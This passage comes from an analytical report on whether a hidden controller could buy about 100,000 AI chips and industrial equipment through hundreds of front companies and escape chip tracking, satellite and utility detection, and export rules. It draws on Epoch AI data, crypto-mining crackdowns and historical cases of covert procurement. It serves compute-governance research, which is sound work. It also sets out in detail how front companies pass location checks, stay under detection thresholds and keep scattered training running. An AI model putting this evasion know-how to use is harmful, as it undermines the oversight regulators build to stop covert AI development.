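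Timing adds to the problem because Epoch AI counts most chips when the manufacturer records the revenue, which can happen when they reach a company that assembles servers. Assembly, delivery and installation may then take months. The 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 average about 420,000 a month, and monthly sales were much higher near the end of that period. At any time, therefore, the chips that have been counted but not yet installed amount to several times the controller's stock.

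The figures also stop at the end of 2025. The total has grown since then, so a stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents is now a smaller share of it. But ownership is also becoming more concentrated, and chips owned by five large companies cannot also belong to a small front. Those five companies rent out much of their computing power, though, so a controller may still be among their customers.

### Tracking chips from the factory

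Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for small, scattered sites. A search has to succeed at every site, and it becomes harder as the sites shrink. Tracking starts at the few plants that make advanced chips, where the manufacturer knows exactly how many exist. If the manufacturer registers each chip and every later owner has to report a sale or move, a chip that drops out of the register can be identified as missing, rather than inferred from a gap between two estimates.

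A full register would also let inspectors choose chips at random. The controller's 100,000 chips would be about 0.5% of a register of 20 million, so 600 random visits would give inspectors a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, however many fronts the controller used. If inspectors left out chips held by the five largest owners, about 175 visits would give the same chance.

Inspectors would find it hard to recognise a front company when they visit one. If they recognise only one in 20, they need about 3,500 visits instead of 175. That would still be few compared with the number of tax audits governments carry out, but each visit would have to include a serious investigation of who owns the company and who uses its computers.

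A register would also have to cover the more than 20 million H100-equivalents that left the factories before any such system existed. Their owners would have to declare them, and a controller could choose not to. These chips will wear out and fall behind newer ones, but a finished AI system could run on them for years.

A registered chip may not be where its owner says it is. Stickers and photographs are easy to fake, as the Supermicro allegations suggest. A more reliable check uses a computer at a known location to send the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away.

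The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius around the centre of Singapore covers the whole main island and part of Malaysia. The method could show that a chip had not gone to Beijing, but not which building it was in.

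The precision of location tracking matters little to a hidden controller, because the 400 fronts can keep their chips where they promised, answer every challenge and pass every location check. Tracking catches chips that move without permission. It would expose the controller only if the register also required reliable information about beneficial owners and someone compared the entries.

Nvidia has begun to ask for more information from neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out. On 30 November 2026, it said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can track processors for government audits, but Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. It also now demands neoclouds' customer lists before it allocates chips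 (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Those lists would show the controller's 400 fronts as separate customers, and a front that buys chips for its own use isn't a neocloud.

New American rules have similar gaps. Since 19 November, a data centre abroad has needed a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is around 760 H100s. A front company with 250 H100s would be at a third of the limit, and the rule wouldn't apply to it at all if it were headquartered outside China.

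### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by location or through inventories. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The act is not yet law, but it has a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

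In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

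How much the act achieves will depend on which checks the Commerce Department chooses. The draft allows location signals, inspections of facilities or statements from the companies. A front company could easily make such a statement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March refers to "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman, who has no legal training, worries that owners could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The Supermicro allegations lend this some support, since Sun and the others allegedly prepared for the inspection the day before.

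The committee's version gives the department up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the first requirements. These would cover chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and the mechanisms would have to verify whether chips have gone to "destinations of concern". The requirements would not apply to a controller whose front companies bought and ran their chips inside the United States.

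## Can computing sites be small enough to escape notice and still be useful?

A controller who has bought 100,000 chips through front companies still has to run them somewhere. In one building, the chips would need a large cooling plant. Spread over 400 sites, they would draw only 250 kilowatts at each, which is much easier to overlook, but the sites could exchange data only over ordinary network links. This limit barely affects some uses of AI chips and badly hampers others, so the smallest useful site depends on what the controller wants the chips to do.

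### What a site looks like from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group studies large AI data centres, lists the features that distinguish them from warehouses and factories in satellite images: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and a substation that connects it to the grid.

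These features are hard to miss at 100,000 H100-equivalents. The world's leading AI data centres were that size in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes Colossus, the AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has twice as many chips. It has three substations, cooling towers, rows of chillers and its own gas turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines in April 2025, although xAI's permits were for 15. xAI began removing the extra ones after residents complained.

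Koopmanschap and Barten describe how smaller sites leave less evidence. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to remove about 10 megawatts of heat, probably with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers need a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look odd.

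A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can be cooled by air-cooled chillers, long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioning found on 43% of US commercial buildings. The controller's fronts, with 250 chips each, fall between these two sizes.

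Some large sites also lack the usual features. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. They rely mainly on a test of Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier, which found every sampled site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

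Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that can find half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might work well at 5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The facts about cooling equipment are a stronger reason than the four misses to expect detection to get harder somewhere in this range.

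A program that looks for small sites must also avoid flagging too many ordinary buildings. If it searched a million commercial buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have 10,000 false leads to check while looking for a few hundred fronts.

A site that stays under a fixed megawatt limit can also hide more computing power each year, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers, or 1.2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. By the third quarter of 2028, it expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

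Analysts rarely start a search with satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists considers them better for following construction than for finding data centres from scratch. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering the land area of the United States would cost around $140 million. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres wide, so a 2,000-square-metre building covers only about 20 of them.

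Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases, and then looks for it in images and permit documents. A front can move about 30 servers into an existing building without clearing land or announcing the site.

Epoch AI's database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025 and 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the rest probably isn't hidden, since Epoch AI mainly looks for the largest sites. It says data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing, and each of the controller's sites is 400 times smaller than that threshold.

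### What power companies know

A data centre can look like a warehouse, but its electricity bill can still reveal what it is. The power company may find out even earlier, when the owner asks for a connection. xAI asked the Memphis utility for 150 megawatts and then for another 150, and the utility published a satellite picture with two of the substations marked. A request for 250 kilowatts, roughly what a large supermarket uses, would not lead a utility to publish a map.

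Once the site is running, its meter shows how the load changes over the day. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas computers running around the clock draw nearly the same amount at all hours. But cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and many factories have flat loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten find that even a hidden site drawing 10 megawatts would be one of many sites that size. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power continuously.

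A utility could narrow the search by comparing each customer's load with its stated business. A furniture shop that uses 250 kilowatts all night would be worth a visit, but a regional cloud provider would not, because cloud providers normally use that much power overnight. A front company can therefore admit to running a small data centre and hide only who controls it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts, so the controller's 400 sites would add between 1% and 4% to the total.

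Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an owner can avoid the utility by generating power on site. For a small front, this could easily attract more attention than it avoids. A diesel generator supplying 250 kilowatts burns about 1,600 litres a day, so it needs regular fuel deliveries, and it makes noise and fumes. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit even for backup generators.

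### Illegal mining in Malaysia

Illegal cryptocurrency mining is a real-world test of how well utilities find small computing sites. The machines run day and night, as AI chips often do, and their owners have good reason to hide them.

Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad, found 13,827 premises that were using electricity illegally to mine bitcoin between 2020 and August 2025, according to Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025). The utility lost 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion.

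Most of these sites were probably tiny. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that the authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid. An Iranian official says newer mining machines draw 2 to 3.5 kilowatts each, so 25 of them would draw between 50 and 90 kilowatts, much less than one of the controller's fronts. The authorities have therefore found thousands of sites far below 10 megawatts, which satellite evidence alone would not lead us to expect.

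But the miners were stealing the electricity. Khoo and Yunus's *RM5bil lost to power theft* reports that TNB watches for sudden rises in demand and checks meters for tampering. TNB has also piloted meters on the transformers that supply groups of customers. If a transformer's meter records much more power than its customers' meters do in total, someone has probably bypassed a meter.

This is a material balance for electricity, and it can't expose the controller's fronts because they pay for all the electricity they use. A smart meter could still show their steady load, but that would expose them only if the utility treated a paying customer as suspicious.

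Finding a site didn't always reveal who ran it either. Khoo and Yunus give a slightly later total of 14,489 premises, which led to only 77 formal investigations. In 85 cases, someone had misused the registered customer's identity. The government now warns landlords to make tenants open electricity accounts in their own names.

Nobody knows how many mines TNB has missed, so the number of discoveries doesn't give a detection rate. Malay Mail (2026) reports that in May 2026 the deputy energy minister estimated that illegal mining was still costing about 700 million ringgit a year. The average for 2020 to August 2025 was about 800 million. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that thousands of discoveries have not come close to ending illegal mining.

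### Illegal mining in Iran

Illegal miners in Iran resemble the controller's fronts more closely because some have an ordinary account with the utility. Electricity there is heavily subsidised, and an official quoted by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, said most illegal miners pose as industrial businesses to get it cheaply. Inspectors have found machines in factories with subsidised connections and in underground tunnels.

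*Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (Iran International, 2025) reports that the authorities had seized more than 240,000 machines in three years, which together used about 800 megawatts. The state electricity company, Tavanir, estimated that another 700,000 were still running and using about 2,000 megawatts, 20 times as much as the controller's 100,000 chips. On these figures, the authorities had found roughly a quarter of the machines.

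An internet outage during the 2025 conflict with Israel gave Tavanir a rare chance to estimate how much power illegal crypto miners use in total. The outage cut miners off from their networks, and national electricity use fell by 2,400 megawatts. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025) reports that Tavanir attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal machines shutting down. Tavanir was probably too confident in this explanation, since war and the loss of the internet would also close offices and factories. The official quoted by ForkLog gave a lower total of 1,400 megawatts.

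Even if Tavanir was right about the total, it couldn't locate the machines from the drop alone. One of its deputy directors said finding them was difficult, especially in large industrial areas, and that help from the public had been crucial. The company offered rewards of up to about $2,300 for tips. Iran was still offering rewards a year later, according to *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026).

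One Iranian mine was about the size of a front. Officials in Ahvaz found 108 machines in an abandoned village factory, where they would have drawn 220 to 380 kilowatts. The mine had caused voltage drops across the area, and residents had complained. A front on a modern industrial estate could avoid these problems by requesting a connection large enough for its load.

The controller's sites would also be much harder to detect from grid-wide demand than Iran's miners, who accounted for about 3% of peak demand in a country that was short of power. Divided among a dozen countries, the controller's 100 megawatts would come to about 8 megawatts in each, which no grid operator would notice.

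Mining without a licence was illegal, so finding the machines was enough for an inspector to establish an offence. The controller's fronts would have the required paperwork. The mining cases are therefore better evidence that officials can find small sites than that they would recognise a front.

### Heat, power and cannabis

Indoor cannabis farms leave similar traces because the plants need strong lamps. In the US Supreme Court case *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected a man in Oregon of growing cannabis at home. They had his electricity records and tips from informants, and a thermal camera showed that his garage roof and one wall were warmer than the rest of the house. A judge issued a search warrant based on this evidence, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

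The power records helped confirm a suspicion the agents already had. In the same case, the Supreme Court held that scanning a home with such a camera is a search and normally requires a warrant, but the ruling concerned a private house, not business premises.

The same signs can mislead investigators about the purpose of a site. In May 2021, police near Birmingham, England, raided an industrial unit they believed was a cannabis farm. A police drone had detected a lot of heat coming from it. Inside they found about 100 computers mining bitcoin with stolen electricity.

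### Running a finished model at many sites

If the controller has a finished AI model and only wants to run it, scattering the chips is only a small handicap, because copies of the model need to exchange only text. A million words of English take up about 6 megabytes, no more than a photograph or two.

The main constraint is memory. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2,000 gigabytes and an H100 chip has 80, so one copy needs at least 25 chips. A site with 250 chips could hold at most ten copies. Four hundred such sites could do almost as much work running the model as one large data centre.

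A site with ten chips couldn't hold one copy of a large AI model. Several sites could each store part of the model, but then data would have to cross the internet for every word the model produced. The controller could also use a smaller and probably less capable model. In the splitting model, 10,000 fronts with ten chips each were a bad choice because every front adds its own risk of discovery. They would also be much less useful for running a large AI model.

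Scattered sites are also harder to maintain. A few technicians can replace failed parts in a single building, but 400 buildings in a dozen countries need either local staff or a lot of travel. The controller could instead leave broken servers switched off, but would slowly lose computing power.

### Why training needs so much communication

During training, the chips must repeatedly combine their results. A developer typically gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a different share of the data. After each batch, every group calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups average these changes, update all the copies and start the next batch. Each exchange involves a number for every parameter, and training a large model may take hundreds of thousands of exchanges.

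Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, as an example. If the groups had home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days and the training about 5,000 years. Business lines that carry a gigabit per second would reduce these times to 12 hours and about 320 years.

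Low-communication training reduces this transmission time by exchanging updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites average their changes. The copies drift apart between exchanges, but the researchers found only a small loss of performance. Sites can also send each number in 8 bits instead of 32, which cuts the data sent to a quarter. Together, the two changes would cut the 320 years of transmission to about two months. Later versions send the data while the chips continue to compute, so much of this time doesn't lengthen the training.

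The drift gets worse as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that a developer using eight sites instead of one needs 1.5 times as much computing power to get an equally good model. If the same pattern continues, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as one site.

The table applies this rule to the controller's 100,000 chips. The last column shows how many chips in a single data centre would train an equally good model in the same time.

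| Chips at each site | Sites | Power at each site | Cooling seen from outside | Equivalent chips for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 100 megawatts | A large cooling plant | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers | 64,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like a hospital's | 41,000 |
| 250 | 400 | 250 kilowatts | Small chillers or air conditioning | 31,000 |
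| 100 | 1,000 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 26,000 |

With 400 fronts, the controller loses about two thirds of its computing power for training. That is a large loss, but a controller who values secrecy might accept it. Most of the loss comes early, since going from one site to 100 loses 59,000 chips' worth of training, while going from 100 to 1,000 loses another 15,000. The figures for large numbers of sites are extrapolated from experiments with eight, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate for 10,000 naive.

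### How far behind is decentralised training?

At the end of 2025, the largest models trained from scratch over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI found that the computing used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

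Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training networks will catch up with leading data centres this decade, mainly because they rely on volunteers and small companies and would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, had about a 300th of the effective speed of a leading data centre. Epoch AI compares such networks with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, and with Bitcoin, whose miners have built about $30 billion worth of infrastructure. It concludes that decentralised training networks might grow by a factor of between 30 and 3,000.

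This forecast applies less to the controller, who already has the chips. If the 100,000 H100s run at 30% of their peak speed, as Epoch AI assumes for large data centres, they perform about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about 65 times as many as Templar. Allowing for the loss from scattering, they would need about a year to match the computing used to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. By then, the leading developers would be using several times as much. A controller who wanted the most capable model would probably do better to steal or download one and use the fronts to run it.

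Experiments from 2026 make training across scattered sites look more practical. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can often provide. In tests, Gemma 4 models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% across a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for those trained conventionally. But the training across regions used a few well-equipped sites belonging to one company, and the model was small by current standards.

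Google designed the new version to cope with failures. Each site can continue without waiting for the others, and in tests, training continued after whole sites dropped out. In simulations with many hardware failures, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for the conventional method. If investigators closed one of a controller's fronts, the other 399 could therefore finish the training, unless the first led investigators to the rest.

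Covenant AI also trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that its computers spent about 95% of the time computing and 5% waiting for data. Rahman concludes that developers could use scattered hardware to evade rules that depend on finding large computing clusters, and that regulators therefore need other safeguards, such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

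### Training that consists mostly of running

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its initial training, suits scattered sites better. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Separate copies of the model can make these attempts without communicating with one another. They send back text and occasionally download an updated model.

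The copies can work with a version of the model that is several updates old. Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with attempts from more than 800 groups of computers. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model, according to Epoch AI. A controller with a stolen model could therefore improve it by generating attempts at most of its small sites and updating the model at one larger site. The larger site would be easier to find, but it could be much smaller than a data centre that held all 100,000 chips.

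### From heat to network traffic

Training a model from scratch across many sites creates evidence that a single hidden data centre wouldn't. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the distinctive traffic of a training run normally stays on the building's internal network, where outsiders can't see it. When the controller divides the chips among 400 buildings, that traffic has to travel over telecoms companies' lines.

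With 500 steps between exchanges and 8 bits per number, each site training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 would send about 630 terabytes over the whole run, or an average of 160 megabits per second if the run lasted a year. A small cloud provider or a visual-effects studio might send that much, so the volume at any one front would not look suspicious. Seferis and Fist expect the traffic to follow a regular pattern. Encryption wouldn't hide this pattern, but a telecoms company would have to compare its customers to find it.

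## Can factories and robots be built up from small purchases?

A controller who scatters AI chips over 400 sites loses some computing power, but every site still works. A production line split among 400 buildings can't make anything until the controller brings its parts together. Equipment has a minimum workable size, the smallest amount that can do the job at all. That is roughly one server for AI chips, one panel for solar power, and a building full of machines that cost billions of dollars for an advanced chip plant.

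Splitting the orders for a plant like that may hide the buying, but the plant will be just as large. A failed order can also set the controller back more than it would with chips. If investigators close one of the 400 chip-buying fronts, the controller keeps 99.75% of the chips. But suppose a machine needs 100 different parts, a separate front orders each one, and each order has a 1% chance of failing. The chance that all 100 parts arrive is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If one is missing, the other 99 are useless until the controller finds a replacement.

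Ordering every part from two sellers would raise the chance of a complete set to 99%. It would also double the number of sellers who might become suspicious, and it doesn't work for a part that only one company makes.

### Chip plants

Advanced chip plants depend on several such parts. The hardest to replace is ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. ASML shipped 48 of these in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and plans to ship more than 60 in 2026, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). A front that bought one would take about 2% of a year's world supply. The front's name would also stand out on a customer list of a few famous chipmakers, such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung.

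A new customer would also have to wait, because ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, more than its sales for the year. A controller could try to copy the machine instead, but ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and the controller would have to copy many of their products too.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can currently build a covert plant for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. It would also need advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and logic chips, where they say TSMC has no rival of comparable scale or quality. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise says that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and suggests that international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. *Technical Requirements for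 Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists further measures, including watching for new plants being built and using satellites and electricity data to confirm that closed plants stay closed. All of these are expert judgements that have not been tested against a real covert attempt, because none is known.

The obstacle could shrink if developers learn to build dangerous AI systems with less computing, because older kinds of chip might then be good enough, and simpler plants can make those. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even these plants would be easier to find than the computing sites they supplied, so inspectors would lose track of the sites first.

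None of this stops a controller from buying 100,000 finished chips, but it matters if the controller expects the rest of the world to stop selling and so needs to make its own replacements.

### Power equipment

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make more than 70% of the world's gas turbines, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports 116 gigawatts under contract at GE Vernova, 69 at Siemens Energy and more than 30 at Mitsubishi. GE Vernova can make about 20 gigawatts of turbines a year, so its backlog would take almost six years to clear. Siemens Energy's customers wait about three years.

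More than half of GE Vernova's total is reservations, which hold a customer's place in the queue before it places a firm order. A front would therefore have to approach the manufacturer years before it needed the turbine, and then survive until delivery. The queue may get shorter, since *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company told investors in October that orders and reservations had slowed.

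None of this is much of a barrier for a small buyer. The controller's chips draw 100 megawatts, which a few aeroderivative turbines (small turbines based on aircraft engines) could supply. GE Vernova signed contracts for 61 of them in one quarter, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). The controller can also buy electricity from the grid.

An industrial base would be harder to build up from small purchases. Suppose it needs 30 gigawatts of electricity, nearly as much as Britain generates on average. S&P Global (2026) reports that Siemens Energy expects the world to install 110 to 120 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, so the controller would need about a quarter of a year's supply. Energy Central puts the cost of a new gas plant at nearly $2,800 per kilowatt, which would bring the total to about $84 billion. The controller could split the capacity among 400 ordinary-looking stations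 of 75 megawatts each, but most of the orders would still go to the same three manufacturers.

Large transformers, which change the voltage where a power station or factory joins the grid, pose a similar problem. Manufacturers usually build them to order, and buyers can wait years. Solar panels don't pose this problem, because they work in any number and come from many sellers. But panels producing an average of 30 gigawatts over a year would cover well over a thousand square kilometres.

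### Robots

Anyone can buy a humanoid robot, and each works on its own. The difficulty for a hidden buyer is that the market is still small. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives the research firm Omdia's estimate of about 13,000 robots shipped in 2025, somewhat below Denain and Rivière's 16,000. Three Chinese companies, AgiBot (5,168), Unitree (4,200) and UBTECH (1,000), shipped about 80% of them.

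Shipments have since grown very fast. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, 86% of them by five companies, and forecasts more than 50,000 for the year. If each of the 400 fronts bought ten robots, the total of 4,000 would be about 31% of Omdia's count for 2025 but only 8% of the 2026 forecast. Someone who waits another year or two may be able to buy the same number unnoticed.

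But many of these robots would be of little use in a factory. Counterpoint Research reports that entertainment, research and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing 5%. Manufacturing and warehousing together received about 4,000 robots, so a controller who wanted 4,000 for factory work would have to buy as many as all the world's factories and warehouses did in six months.

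The controller could build robots instead. China Daily (2026) reports that Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics were among the companies that each shipped 150 to 500 humanoids in 2025, so a business can evidently assemble robots at that scale, though perhaps not at a profit. The minimum workable size is therefore far lower for robot assembly than for chipmaking. If each of the 400 fronts ran a workshop that made 250 robots a year, together they would make 100,000, twice the number forecast for the whole world in 2026.

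Their orders for parts would be harder to disguise. A humanoid has dozens of joints, and most need an actuator, which combines a motor with a gear reducer that lowers the motor's speed to increase its force. At 30 actuators per robot, 100,000 robots would need three million. Relatively few companies make precise gear reducers in quantity, and China makes most of the world's strong rare-earth magnets, which go into the motors.

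But having few suppliers helps investigators only if the buyer takes a noticeable share of what those suppliers sell. Electric cars and wind turbines use the same magnets in much larger amounts, so a magnet maker would probably see nothing odd. A maker of gear reducers, which sells mainly to robot companies, would be more likely to notice three million extra orders from unfamiliar workshops.

The table compares a small and a large purchase of each kind of equipment. The purchase sizes are examples, not estimates of what a controller would need.

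| Equipment | World supply | Small purchase | Share | Large purchase | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 1 million | 5% |
| EUV machines | 48 in 2025 | 1 | 2% | 10 | 21% |
| Gas turbines | 110 to 120 gigawatts a year | 100 megawatts | 0.1% | 30 gigawatts | 25 to 27% |
| Humanoid robots | 50,000 forecast for 2026 | 4,000 | 8% | 100,000 | 200% |

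### Iraq's hidden programme

Several governments have tried to assemble large secret plants from goods bought abroad. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme of the 1980s is the best documented, because the UN Security Council forced Iraq to explain it after the Gulf War. Enriching uranium for a bomb is also a fair test because it has a minimum workable size. One enrichment machine produces very little, so a country needs a plant full of them.

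Davis and Kay (1992), both UN inspectors, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion. In 1982, Iraq began work on electromagnetic separation, a 1940s enrichment method that uses very large magnets. Foreign intelligence agencies and the IAEA missed this work for nine years, even though much of the early research took place at a site IAEA inspectors were visiting.

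Iraq bought machine tools, computers and components through front companies and middlemen in Europe and the United States. It also bought into suppliers. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001) describes H&H Metalform, a German firm of seven people with annual sales of about 1 million marks. The firm won an Iraqi contract worth 27.4 million marks, and an Iraqi company then took half ownership in exchange for a loan. In October 1987, a company acting for Iraq acquired a machine-tool maker based in Britain, which became part of the Matrix Churchill group (exportcontrols.info, *Matrix Churchill Group*).

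Sellers who understand what a purchase is for may not tell anyone. In one of the larger deals, Iraqi officials asked two German companies to supply a foundry for about $120 million and gave them a cover story. The companies' representatives saw through it but were still willing to sell, and the deal failed because Iraq turned down their offer.

American officials had some of the records. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* found that front companies for every known nuclear, chemical and missile site in Iraq had bought American computers. The Commerce Department approved exports it knew would end up in military programmes.

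Iraq hardly needed to break export rules to equip itself for electromagnetic separation. Any research laboratory could buy the necessary equipment, and a European foundry cast the iron for the magnets on an order from Iraq's state electricity organisation. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantity should have made intelligence agencies suspicious. Analysts had ruled the method out as slow and inefficient, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), so they weren't looking for the goods it required.

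The plant itself was impossible to conceal. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, the main building measured 80 by 120 metres. The 132 transformers beside it, each of about a megawatt, were fed by a 175-megawatt substation, which could have supplied more than enough power for the controller's 100,000 chips. American planners spotted the site during the war but thought it might make missiles or centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that most countries use for enrichment. They learned its importance almost by accident, when a plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out.

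After the war, a defector who said he was an electrical engineer described the project, and inspectors photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying equipment away. Iraq then admitted to the enrichment programme. The war, the defector and the inspections exposed the programme, whose purchases nobody had added up.

Iraq's experience therefore counts against the idea that a plant's size will reveal its purpose, since people saw the building and misjudged what it was for. But the size of the task did hold Iraq back. It rejected gaseous diffusion, another enrichment method, partly because it expected the purchases to attract attention. Front companies could obtain the parts for Tarmiya, but Iraq was slow to get the plant working. It had been installing roughly one separator a month since January 1990, and eight of the planned 70 were running when the bombing began. At that pace, the other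 62 would have taken about five more years.

A private controller would find most of this harder. Iraq governed the land, kept outsiders away from the surrounding area and could order its own ministries to help. Davis and Kay add that the United States had favoured Iraq in its war with Iran, which may have made foreign officials less willing to look closely.

### The Khan network

The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan didn't have that much territory to hide in, at least when he was selling to others. Before that, he bought equipment for Pakistan's own enrichment plant, largely through companies in other countries, including Japan and Singapore. Khan said in 1999 that these companies added a commission of 15% to 25% to the price. On the controller's $3 billion of chips, the same commission would be $450 million to $750 million. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the method worked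 in that case, although Western governments had received many hints about it.

Khan's network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) traces Khan's activities over about 30 years and notes that their full extent remains unknown.

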